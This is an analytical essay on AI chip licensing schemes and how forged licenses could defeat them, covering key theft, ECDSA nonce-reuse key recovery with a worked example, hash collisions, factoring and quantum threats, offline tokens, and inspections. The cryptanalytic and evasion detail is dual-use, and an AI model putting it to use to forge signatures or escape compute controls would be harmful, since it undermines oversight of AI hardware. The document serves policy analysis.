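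An authority that holds the only copy of a signing key can permit a chip to run or refuse. A thief with a second copy can also permit it, but apart from the lockout attack, he can't stop the authority from permitting it too. The authority would lose its power to refuse, which is the reason for having licenses, because the thief could license a chip that it had refused.

### Who would gain from forging licenses?

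Smugglers have a motive to forge licenses, since a chip that keeps working is worth far more than one that stops within a week. But they may not need to. Petrie points out that they could apply to the authority under false pretenses, which would be easier than getting its key. Forged licenses would become attractive if the authority checked applications carefully or inspected data centers, though a smuggler would still be more likely to buy them than make them. Petrie is mainly concerned with a better-equipped attacker, a secret project with about $1 billion and expertise in hardware.

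A state under sanctions could use forged licenses on a larger scale, and the threat of exposure might do little to deter it. Forgery would help it most if it depended on foreign chips, because a state that could make equally good chips could build them without the license check.

A state that had signed a treaty limiting AI would have more reason to keep its forgeries secret. Aarne and Petrie discuss a government that claims to have lost some chips but has moved them to a hidden data center. One remedy is to prove to the other parties that nobody has issued licenses for the missing chips, which should mean that the chips aren't running. This proof fails if the government can forge licenses, because the chips could be running even though the official records correctly show that no licenses were issued for them.

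Forgery could also undermine an arrangement in which two rival blocs must approve each other's licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest such a mutual veto to stop either bloc from getting too far ahead in AI. A bloc that could forge its rival's signature could keep its own chips working without the rival's approval while refusing to approve the rival's licenses.

In a simple model of an AI race between two rivals, an agreement would probably hold if the first side to break it had at most a 75 percent chance of winning. This result assumes that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and that each side values winning only moderately more than the existing balance of power. Secretly forging licenses would tend to raise the cheater's chance of winning, because the other side wouldn't know to respond.

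Some treaty designs would make forgery unnecessary for a member state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers letting a chip run if any one of several governments has signed its license, so that no single government could shut it down. A government could then use its own key to secretly license its hidden chips, and an outside thief would only need to steal any one of the several keys. Requiring every government to sign would solve both problems, but then any one of them could stop the chips by refusing.

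An employee of the authority who could get extra licenses signed might profit without owning any chips, by selling the licenses to smugglers a few at a time. The signatures would be valid, and the licenses would count as forged only because the authority had never decided to issue them.

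## How could the signing key be stolen or computed?

A corrupt official can sell licenses without seeing the license-signing key, but an outside forger needs the key or a flaw that makes chips accept signatures the authority never made. The forger might steal the key, misuse the machine that holds it, or compute the private key from the public one. The authority might also leak the key through faulty signing software, or choose a key that is too short or a hash that is too weak. Companies have lost control of their signatures in all of these ways, though the private keys computed so far have been short or badly made.

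### Theft and misuse

Petrie recommends keeping the license-signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that signs files without releasing the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but the module still signs whatever an authorized computer sends it. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. DigiNotar kept its keys in such modules, but the intruder used them to sign at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of these, for google.com, to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Investigators couldn't reconstruct the full list of false certificates from the company's records, so browser makers stopped trusting any of its certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A license authority couldn't withdraw its key so easily, because honest owners' chips would also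 stop working unless they had a backup verification key.

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into email accounts using a stolen copy of a key that Microsoft had created to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group forged tokens with the key, and a separate flaw made Microsoft's servers accept them for business and government accounts too. One of the mailboxes the group read belonged to the US Commerce Secretary, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. A licensing office would have to protect its key from the same kind of attacker, probably with fewer security staff than Microsoft.

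### Faulty signing

An authority can also give its key away without a break-in. With ECDSA, the signature method in Petrie's security blocks, each signature needs a fresh secret number k. If the signer uses the same k twice, both signatures have the same r, and anyone who holds them can subtract one equation from the other:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / k

Everything here except k is public, so this gives k, and then the private key follows:

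d = (s₁k − z₁) / r

With small made-up numbers, suppose r is 10, one license has z = 30 and s = 5, and another has z = 10 and s = 4. Then k = (30 − 10) / (5 − 4) = 20, and d = (5 × 20 − 30) / 10 = 7. Real values have about 77 digits, but the arithmetic is still easy for a computer.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, a games console that ran only software Sony had signed. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow told a hacker conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same k for every signature, so the group could calculate Sony's private keys. A few days later, the hacker George Hotz published one of the console's most important keys. Owners could then sign their own programs, or pirated games, and the console would run them as if Sony had signed them. Sony sued Hotz, who settled and promised not to tamper with its products again, but thousands of people had already copied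 the key.

A license authority would be more exposed to this kind of mistake than Sony was, because it would sign far more often. A legitimate data center with 10,000 chips could receive 20 million signatures a day for its security blocks, and its owner could search them for a repeated r. An attacker can also compute the key if k never repeats but some of its bits are known. In 2024 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that PuTTY, a popular remote login program, always set the first nine bits of k to zero for one type of key, so about 60 signatures were enough to recover such a key.

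Bad key generation can also expose the signing key. Researchers at Masaryk University reported in 2017 that security chips made by Infineon used a shortcut to find the prime numbers for RSA, another common signature method, and that the shortcut left a pattern outsiders could exploit. The researchers estimated that calculating a 2,048-bit private key from the public key would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or a few days on many rented cloud cores. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of the flaw. The chips were certified security products, much like the modules in which a licensing authority might generate its own key.

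### Short keys and weak hashes

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key, so N has to be too large to factor. Texas Instruments signed the operating systems of its graphing calculators with 512-bit RSA keys. In 2009, hobbyist Benjamin Moody factored N for the TI-83 Plus in about ten weeks on a home computer. Volunteers pooled their computers to factor the keys for other models, and owners could then install their own operating systems. The company sent legal notices to websites that had posted the keys, but the calculators still accepted the new signatures.

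Mathematicians first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, the year the TI-83 Plus went on sale. That took hundreds of computers, and perhaps nobody expected hobbyists to repeat it for a calculator. By 2015 researchers could do it in four hours on rented machines for about $75. An AI chip may have a shorter working life than a calculator, but an authority that builds a verification key into the chip's circuits also has to guess how cheap an attack will become.

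The Flame malware, found in 2012 on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, is the closest precedent for an attack on a licensing system. Its makers exploited Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing service without stealing or computing a Microsoft key. The service let companies prove they had paid for employees to use a shared Windows server, and it automatically signed a certificate for each company that registered. The certificates were meant only for licensing, but Microsoft had linked them to its main root of trust without properly restricting their use, so Windows would also accept them as proof that Microsoft had approved a program.

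On Windows XP and earlier versions, an unmodified certificate from the service could sign code. Newer versions rejected it because of one entry, so Flame's makers used a hash collision to get around this. A signature covers only a document's hash, so it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. The service used the hash function MD5, and researchers had shown in 2004 that they could make two documents with the same MD5 hash. Flame's makers prepared a harmless certificate request and a second certificate that could sign code on any version of Windows, arranged so that both had the same MD5 hash. This required predicting the serial number and time that Microsoft's service would insert. The service signed the harmless version, and they copied its signature onto the second certificate. They could then sign malware that passed as a Windows update, and infected machines offered it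 to others on the same network.

Flame matters for AI chips because the damage spread beyond licensing, which Microsoft's engineers presumably didn't expect. A chip's firmware has a separate signing key, so a forged license should not affect it. But if a chip maker put both keys under one root certificate for convenience and failed to restrict what each could sign, someone who broke the licensing service could take over the chips as well as unlock them.

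A Flame-style collision attack on the licenses looks difficult. The owner would have to make two license files with the same hash, one that the authority was willing to sign and one with a bigger allowance or another chip's number. To do this he would need to control part of the signed text, but in these designs he supplies only a device ID or a 128-bit nonce, far less than Flame's makers controlled. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, the usual hash function today.

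### The factoring records of 2026

If the design is sound and the staff are careful, the forger is left with calculating the private key from the verification key. Until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had factored was RSA-250, which has 250 digits, or 829 bits. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, with the work spread over tens of thousands of machines.

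The best published method, the number field sieve, factors N by finding two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For example, 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4, or 2², when divided by 77, so 77 divides (9 − 2)(9 + 2), which gives the factors 7 and 11. For large numbers, the method first collects a huge number of partial matches, a step called sieving, and then solves an enormous matrix to combine them into squares. Sieving took 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years used to factor RSA-250. Many machines can share the sieving, but they have to exchange data constantly to work on the matrix.

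Two factoring records were set within 16 days in September 2026. First, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, using graphics processors and AI agents, as kjfriedo reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu had first said he used pencil and paper, which Scientific American called dubious. Then Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used the company's Claude model to factor the 896-bit RSA-896 and published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026). He ran the computation on idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running at once.

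These results are far from the key sizes in use. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure. Multiplying that by the 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 gives about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. The site describes the new records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

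By the same formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key, which some old equipment still uses, would take only about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. The smuggling ring's 10,000 chips could do that much work in about a month if the matrix step didn't slow them down. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AI agents, working with cryptographers, found one method that reduces the computation needed to forge a signature and another that reduces the computation needed to factor the key.

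None of this applies directly to ECDSA, because the number field sieve doesn't work on elliptic curves. The best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 point additions. A million machines, each doing ten billion additions a second, would need about 10^15 years.

### Shor's algorithm

A large quantum computer could break both methods with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. To factor N, the algorithm picks another number and examines the remainders when that number's powers are divided by N. For N = 15 and the number 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and 4² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. So 15 divides 4² − 1 = (4 − 1)(4 + 1), which gives the factors 3 and 5.

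For an N of 2,048 bits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can put many exponents into superposition, a combined state in which one calculation acts on all of them. Measuring the result immediately would yield a single random remainder, which is useless, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform. This makes outcomes that fit the length of the cycle reinforce one another, while the rest nearly cancel out. A measurement then gives a strong clue to the length, and ordinary arithmetic can use that clue to find the length and then the factors of N.

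For elliptic curves, the repeating pattern is in the point aG + bQ as the whole numbers a and b change. G is a fixed point on the curve, and Q is the public key, which equals dG, where d is the private key. The point therefore stays the same if a goes up by d and b goes down by 1. Shor's algorithm finds that shift, which contains d.

The attacker needs only G, which is in a published standard, and Q, the verification key, which is in every chip. He doesn't have to approach the authority or even own a chip that requires licenses, and the calculation leaves no trace. Keeping Q secret wouldn't help for long, because he could rearrange the equation a chip uses to check a signature and calculate two possible values of Q from one license, then use a second license to tell which is right.

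Estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed to break RSA have fallen quickly. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, though the computation would take longer, at just under a week. He assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error correction every microsecond.

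In 2026 a group in Sydney estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. They replaced Gidney's error-correcting code with LDPC codes, which need fewer physical qubits for each reliable qubit but generally require connections between distant qubits. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the claim "entirely plausible" but said he hadn't verified the details.

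A team from Caltech and the startup Oratomic, also in 2026, studied quantum computers that use individual atoms as qubits. They estimated that about 26,000 qubits could break a standard 256-bit elliptic curve in a few days, and about 100,000 could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in three months. ECDSA is therefore the easier of the two for a quantum computer to break, although it is harder for an ordinary computer. The team also described a machine of about 10,000 qubits, which would take much longer. One critic calculated that the most compact version would need 117 years to break RSA-2048, and the team replied that this was one extreme of a range of trade-offs.

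A license forger can tolerate a slow machine better than most attackers, because a signing key that takes three months to compute could license chips for years afterward. Three months is a long wait for an attacker who only wants to read one message. The forger's calculation must still finish while the chips are worth using.

No known machine is close to computing a signing key. By spring 2026, experimenters had trapped more than 6,000 atoms that could serve as qubits, within a factor of five of the 26,000 in the elliptic-curve estimate, and had carried out error-corrected operations on arrays of several hundred. The gap is larger than the difference in qubit numbers because Shor's algorithm also needs the machine to run a very long sequence of operations while correcting errors throughout. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored by running the algorithm on quantum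 hardware.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

The estimates of a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048 and 10^15 years for elliptic curves assume that the attacker uses published methods. That assumption became doubtful in early December 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming won't remove them. The two companies are keeping their methods secret and haven't named the affected schemes, but they said that the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum computers, are not affected.

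RSA and elliptic curve keys are the obvious candidates for a key that an attacker could compute. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to replace anything that uses either kind of cryptography, according to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. His advice doesn't establish that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature today. Officials said there was no immediate threat, but researchers expect the attacks to improve, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

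Anthropic has also published an attack on lattice problems, which underlie several of the post-quantum standards, but according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack falls far short of breaking those standards.

"No immediate threat" is less reassuring for a license scheme than for a website, which can change its keys in an afternoon. A chip with an ECDSA verification key in mask ROM would have to withstand every attack discovered during its working life. When Petrie listed attackers, he assumed that a state might know secret weaknesses in RSA or other algorithms, but he didn't discuss the possibility that AI companies would find them first. A licensing authority would regulate the companies with the most capable models, and two of those companies now know more about attacking widely used cryptography than almost anyone outside government.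 Both say they have restricted access to the findings. But if other developers gain the same skill, those with the most to gain from a forged license may also be the best at computing the key.

### Will licensing fail the way copy protection did?

Many security engineers distrust any scheme that tries to control a device in its owner's possession. Film studios, music companies and game makers have tried this for decades with copy protection, also called digital rights management, and determined users have broken most of it. In an essay on governing AI through hardware, Rohlf (2024) finds AI chip licensing very similar to copy protection in both design and enforcement. The attacker has physical access to the chip and can study its firmware for as long as he likes.

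Apple's Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that protects secret data, has resisted attacks well, and supporters of chip governance cite it as a precedent. Rohlf answers that a state trying to escape export controls would invest far more in an attack than people invest in unlocking iPhones. He also points out that chip governance protects nothing if buyers can get equally powerful chips without it.

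Petrie replies, in effect, that licensing can succeed with much weaker protection than a film needs. Someone who cracks one disc can send the film to millions of people who don't have to crack anything, whereas someone who spends a week defeating the license check on one AI chip unlocks only that chip. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few unlocked chips in a university laboratory wouldn't matter.

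Rohlf accepts much the same standard. He wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. He contrasts a software flaw present in every chip, which would be easy to exploit everywhere, with a physically embedded key unique to each chip, which an attacker would have to extract one chip at a time with custom equipment. So the disagreement is mostly about whether engineers can build chips without shared flaws. Petrie's security blocks make the reply more convincing with respect to physical tampering.

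The reply fails if the signing key is broken, because a forger then needs almost no extra effort for each new chip. Suppose a state spent $1 billion to obtain the key, the entire budget of Petrie's best-funded secret project. Spread over 10,000 chips, that would be $100,000 each, four times the assumed $25,000 price of a chip, so buying chips on the black market and tampering with them might be cheaper. Spread over a million chips, it would be $1,000 each. Breaking the key therefore becomes more attractive relative to physical tampering as the number of chips grows, and the scheme is supposed to control large numbers of chips.

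If the key leaks, other forgers can use it without having to steal or compute it themselves, as happened with the PlayStation 3. A state would have good reason to keep the key secret, because publishing it would warn the authority and let rival states forge licenses too. A hobbyist or a disgruntled employee might post it online.

Giving each batch of chips its own key, as Petrie suggests, means a forger has to do more work to forge licenses for more chips, but how much more depends on the attack. Separate keys work well against the theft of a single key, provided the authority doesn't store them all in the same place. A mathematical attack on ECDSA that needed little computation would still defeat every batch, because the forger could repeat the calculation for each verification key. Separate keys would slow down a forger with a quantum computer, but not stop them. With a million chips in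 batches of 10,000, there would be 100 keys to break, and at three days each the machine would finish in about ten months.

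## Why do offline tokens widen the exposure?

Someone with the license-signing key can unlock a chip whether or not it has a network connection. Offline license tokens, which work without a connection, increase both the time before the authority notices the forgery and the time chips keep running after it stops issuing licenses. The authority also can't recall a token it has issued, because the owner could block the recall message, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out.

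### Three ways to renew a license

In a live check, the chip contacts the authority's server whenever it needs more allowance and stays locked until it gets an answer. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, an online forum discussion, sketches such a system, in which Nvidia would rent out its chips instead of selling them. Small circuits called toll units count down and lock much as Petrie's security blocks do. To refill its counter, a toll unit picks a random 128-bit word as a nonce, encrypts it and sends it to Nvidia over the internet. Nvidia decrypts the word and sends it back, and the unit adds perhaps 10^15 operations to its counter.

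Petrie's security blocks also send out a nonce and wait for a signed license, but the owner can deliver the license by any route. He can copy the nonces onto a drive, carry it out of the building and come back with signed licenses. The blocks can't measure how long this takes.

When tokens are issued in advance, the chip doesn't have to send a request. The authority signs licenses 13, 14 and 15 for chip 4417 before the chip needs them, and the chip accepts them in increasing order. Petrie's firmware design works this way, and prepaid electricity meters work similarly. Only the chip's own record of used licenses prevents replay.

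| Arrangement | Replay | Stockpiling | Forgery | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live check with the authority's server | A fresh nonce stops it | The owner has almost nothing to save | Works if the chip asks only for the authority's signature | A registered chip that goes silent stands out within hours |
| Reply to the chip's nonce, by hand or network | A fresh nonce stops it | Limited to the allowance already loaded | Works, but each nonce needs its own forged reply | A silent chip stands out after about one license period |
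| Tokens issued in advance, ordered by a counter | Fails only if the owner can't turn the counter back | Limited only by how many tokens the authority has issued | Works, and a forger can sign years of tokens in one sitting | A silent chip looks normal until its spares should have run out |

Nvidia already offers a similar choice for software that lets several virtual machines share a graphics processor. According to Nvidia, a machine can lease a license from the company's cloud service or from a server in the customer's building that has no link to Nvidia. A machine with no network connection can read its license from a file locked to that machine. These licenses cover software, and the chips would work without them.

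### Why owners want to stay offline

An AI chip can be licensed without a network connection, because the license is a signed file, and its signature is just as valid if the file arrives on a USB drive. This is the usual reply to the common objection that licensed chips would need a network connection and so couldn't work in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. Operators use air gaps to protect medical records, trade secrets and classified work. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest delivering licenses on a physical drive, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let people carry the renewal requests. In Petrie's firmware scheme, the owner of an air-gapped site could email the authority a list of device IDs.

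The reply is correct about air gaps, but critics also worry that whoever signs the licenses can shut down a hospital's or a power company's computers by refusing to sign. Delivering the license as a file on a drive doesn't remove that power. Ansari considers the objection to remote shutdown mainly political, since many states won't accept another government having that much leverage over them. Issuing tokens in advance would soften the problem, because a hospital with a year's supply would have a year to contest a refusal or find other chips. But a year's supply would also let a company keep running its chips for that year, even if the authority urgently wanted to stop it.

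Outages are another reason to allow offline use. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, so that there is time to restore a broken connection before the chips stop. Commercial licensing can be even more lenient. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability without any license, then slows down after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. An authority trying to stop smugglers couldn't allow this, because smugglers could keep full capability by restarting their machines before the 20 minutes ran out.

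Owners also have reasons to avoid constant contact with a regulator. A live server would let the regulator see when each chip was running and, from its network address, roughly where. Petrie expects owners to prefer occasional reports to giving regulators remote access. Tokens issued in advance reveal the least, because the owner can send out a list of device IDs once and afterward only bring files in. With nonces, the owner has to send data out at every renewal.

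### How long can a stockpile last?

Stockpiling means saving genuine licenses for use after the authority stops issuing them. Suppose each license lasts for a time T, and the owner has s spares for a chip when the authority stops. The chip can finish its current license, which has at most T left, and then use the spares:

longest further use = T + sT = (s + 1)T

With Petrie's 6.8-day sample license and ten spares, the chip could run for another 75 days. With 53 spares it could run for a year. An authority that wanted every chip to stop within 30 days could allow only three spares, which gives 27 days.

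License files are small, so the owner can keep spares on any disk instead of in the chip's memory. That makes s the number of licenses the authority has issued for the chip that the chip hasn't used.

The formula limits running time rather than calendar time, because Petrie's meter counts clock cycles. An owner could store a chip with ten spare licenses and use them three years later. Scher and Thiergart mention adding an expiration date to the license, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. Restarts help the authority because each one discards the unused part of a license.

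A nonce prevents most stockpiling, because the owner can't get a license for a number the chip hasn't generated yet. However, Petrie's blocks add each new license to their remaining allowance. Unless the blocks cap the total, an owner could get licenses for one nonce after another and load months of allowance in a day. A power loss would erase the stockpile, and the authority might notice the unusual number of requests.

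The supply of forged licenses is unlimited, because a forger who runs out can sign more. If the chip refused oversized allowances and burned an eFuse for each license, it would eventually run out of fuses. But the designer would have provided enough fuses for the chip's whole working life, so a forger wouldn't run out any sooner than an honest owner.

### Why licenses tend to get longer

The authority can cut chips off fastest if licenses expire quickly and owners have few spares. But fuses are scarce and signing takes work, so designers have reason to choose licenses that last longer.

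Each increase in a fuse counter burns at least one fuse, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Suppose a chip has 100 and should work for five years:

5 years ÷ 100 fuses = 1,826 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days per license

A single spare would then allow more than 36 days of use after a cutoff. With 30 fuses, each license would have to last two months.

These figures assume that the chip never restarts. Each restart would waste a license and therefore a fuse. If the chip restarted once a month, it would use two 18-day licenses between restarts, or 120 over five years. Each license would have to last a full month to stay within 100 fuses. New chips could avoid the shortage, as in Petrie's variant of the security block with 2,000 write-once bits. The shortage is mainly a problem for chips that companies have already built, which the firmware design is meant to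 cover.

Designs with nonces don't need the fuses but require far more signatures. In Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing every block twice a day would take:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

By comparison, the firmware design with 18-day licenses would need fewer than one signature a second for the same million chips. A few ordinary servers could compute 23,000 signatures a second, but Petrie wants the key kept inside hardware security modules. If one module couldn't keep up, the authority would need several, each holding another copy of the key to guard. The simplest way to reduce the load is to use longer licenses, and weekly ones would cut it to about 1,700 signatures a second. The authority could also sign a single list of all a chip's nonces, though each block would need extra circuitry to check that its own nonce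 was on the list.

The same trade-off applies to Nvidia's license servers on a smaller scale. In Nvidia's measurements, they handled 5 to 13 clients a second, depending on the size of the server. With 12-hour leases, the largest configuration could serve 84,000 clients, and Nvidia notes that this number rises in proportion to lease length. A customer short of capacity can therefore lengthen the leases instead of buying another server.

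The measurements assume that each client renews after 15 percent of its lease, or 1.8 hours. A client that has just missed a renewal still has more than ten hours left, which is enough to survive many outages. For servers with no link to Nvidia, customers download license files that are valid for three years. That policy suits a software company whose customers mostly pay, but a chip authority that adopted it might wait three years for a cutoff to take effect.

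### Would a live server stop a forger?

A live check lets the authority refuse immediately, but the chip can't identify who is at the other end of the connection. If it accepts any reply with a valid signature over its nonce, the owner can redirect its requests to a forger's computer, which signs them with the stolen key.

A strict time limit wouldn't help either. If the chip required an answer within a few thousandths of a second, a forger with a computer in the same building could answer faster than the authority.

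The chip has to require something that the license-signing key can't provide, such as proof of the server's identity made with a second private key. A thief would then need both keys, and stealing both is harder if the authority stores them in different places. The second key would add little protection against a mathematical attack if both keys used the same vulnerable method. The toll-unit sketch goes further by giving every unit its own key pair, so one unit's key can't be used in place of another's.

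Live checks make forgery less convenient, because a forger who sells licenses would have to run a server around the clock, and investigators might trace it or customers' governments might block it. With tokens issued in advance, the forger could sell a smuggler five years' worth on a memory card without needing any further contact.

### Comparing licenses issued with licenses used

If a chip reports which licenses it has used, the authority can compare them with the ones it has signed. Suppose the authority has issued a chip licenses up to number 12. If the chip reports that the highest number it has used is 9, the owner has three unused licenses. If it reports 15, at least one license was forged, because the authority never signed number 15.

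Petrie suggests requiring an attestation with this kind of report before the authority issues more licenses. The authority could then cap the number of spare licenses by withholding new ones until the chip had used most of the old ones. The owner of an air-gapped chip could send the report on a drive, but would lose the advantage of sending nothing out.

An authority that checks only license numbers can miss a forgery. The owner could discard the genuine license 12 and load a forged license 12 with ten times the allowance, and the chip would still report 12, as the authority expected. To catch this, the authority would also need the chip to report the total cycles it had run, which should never exceed the sum of the allowances issued. A chip that refused oversized allowances would prevent the trick.

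A more basic weakness of the comparison is that only an owner who wants genuine licenses has to report. An owner with a supply of forged licenses can tell the authority that a chip has failed or been stolen, and never contact the authority about it again. The authority would stop issuing licenses for the chip and assume it had stopped working.

An honest chip with s spare licenses, each lasting T, can run for (s + 1)T without contacting the authority, so an unexplained silence isn't suspicious until that time has passed. This is the same formula as for stockpiling. With 18-day licenses and three spares, the delay is 72 days. The authority could require more frequent reports, but owners would then lose some of the benefits of being offline.

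A dishonest owner could also extract the chip's attestation key and sign a report with any numbers he liked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that companies appear to design most high-performance chips without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break the chips' security. Extraction would still take work on every chip. But if the chips signed attestations with the same method as the licenses, someone who could compute the license-signing key from its public key could probably compute the attestation keys too. The authority would then receive forged reports that matched its records.

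In Petrie's main security-block design, the authority could count only the nonces it had signed, and a block running on forged licenses would send it no nonces to sign.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers giving one country visibility into another's chips without the power to shut them down. A small, known group of the monitored country's own chips would approve license requests, and the other country would watch all communication with those chips. The monitored country could already approve any request it wanted, so the harm from forgery would be that another copy of the approval key would let it do so unobserved.

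### Inspections and power records

Evidence that doesn't depend on any of the chip's keys is more useful against a forger. Inspectors can visit a data center, count its chips and see which ones are running. If chip 4417 is still running two months after its last genuine license should have expired, either its license is forged or its license check has been defeated.

Petrie proposes unannounced inspections to find signs of tampering and confirm that chips are where they should be. A chip with a forged license could pass both checks, because nobody has opened it or altered its circuits. To detect the forgery, inspectors would have to compare what was running with the authority's list of licenses.

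They wouldn't have to check every chip at a large site. If 1 percent of 10,000 chips were running on forged licenses, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The owner might swap chips or their identities before the visit, so inspectors would need to confirm which chip they were examining. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, developed a way to identify a graphics processor by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. The method recognized processors with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Such a fingerprint could expose a decoy that used another chip's attestation key, though it wouldn't show which licenses a chip had used.

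Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, unlike hardware licensing, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. The strictest auditing he describes includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, and the experts who proposed it say it isn't yet feasible. Inspections would at least work at air-gapped sites. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill would allow periodic on-site audits to protect offline data centers, although those audits would check the chips' location.

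Power records can provide some evidence of chip use between visits. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and its owner says 4,000 are in storage. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, including supporting equipment, the 6,000 licensed chips should draw 6 megawatts. If the electricity meter shows 10 megawatts, the other 4,000 are probably running. A hundred extra chips would add only 0.1 megawatts, which ordinary variation in power use could easily hide. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, so a suspicious reading would justify an inspection more readily than a penalty.

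An undeclared site is harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can still detect most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. They cite an image classifier that found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

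Electricity records have the same weakness for small sites. A large, steady load could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. If the owner actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go unnoticed.

The smuggling ring with 10,000 chips is therefore near the limit of what satellites can find, and could get below that limit by splitting its chips among ten buildings. Forged licenses would work equally well in all ten. Splitting the chips would make it harder to use them for a single training run, but the ring could still serve models to customers or run many smaller jobs.

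If governments lost all confidence in the licenses, they could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for states that don't trust each other's chip monitoring, in which they would disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware had no power. This would make forged licenses useless, but it would also stop legitimate use of the chips and end the income from every AI service they had been running.

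## Would a separate secret key for each chip avoid the problem?

A forger with a large quantum computer could calculate the license-signing key from the public key stored in every chip. Giving each chip its own secret key and having it check licenses with a message authentication code (MAC) would prevent this attack, because MACs don't use public keys. However, the forger could still steal secret keys, and this scheme stores them in many more places, including inside the chips.

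### A license with a tag instead of a signature

Suppose chip number i holds a secret 256-bit key, K_i, and the authority keeps a copy. To renew the license of chip 4417:

1. The chip generates a nonce.
2. The owner sends the nonce and the device ID, 4417, to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it looks up K_4417 and computes a tag:

tag = MAC(K_4417, device ID, nonce, allowance)

4. The owner loads the license, which consists of the device ID, nonce, allowance and tag.
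5. The chip computes the tag again with its own copy of K_4417. If the two tags match and the nonce is the one it generated, it adds the allowance.

If the owner changes the allowance, the chip computes a different tag and rejects the license. The owner has no practical chance of guessing the right tag, since a 128-bit tag has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chip can check the license without a network connection.

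Petrie proposes a separate secret key for each of some of his security blocks. Each of these blocks stores a 256-bit key in antifuses, tiny links that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, and the authority encrypts it with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The result is the tag. The message doesn't need to include the allowance if every license adds the same amount, and it doesn't need the device ID because no other block has that key.

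Separate keys also fix a weakness of random nonces. In the signature design, an owner could submit nonces from smuggled chips and claim they came from his registered chips. With separate keys, the authority would compute the tags with the registered chips' keys, and the smuggled chips would reject those tags.

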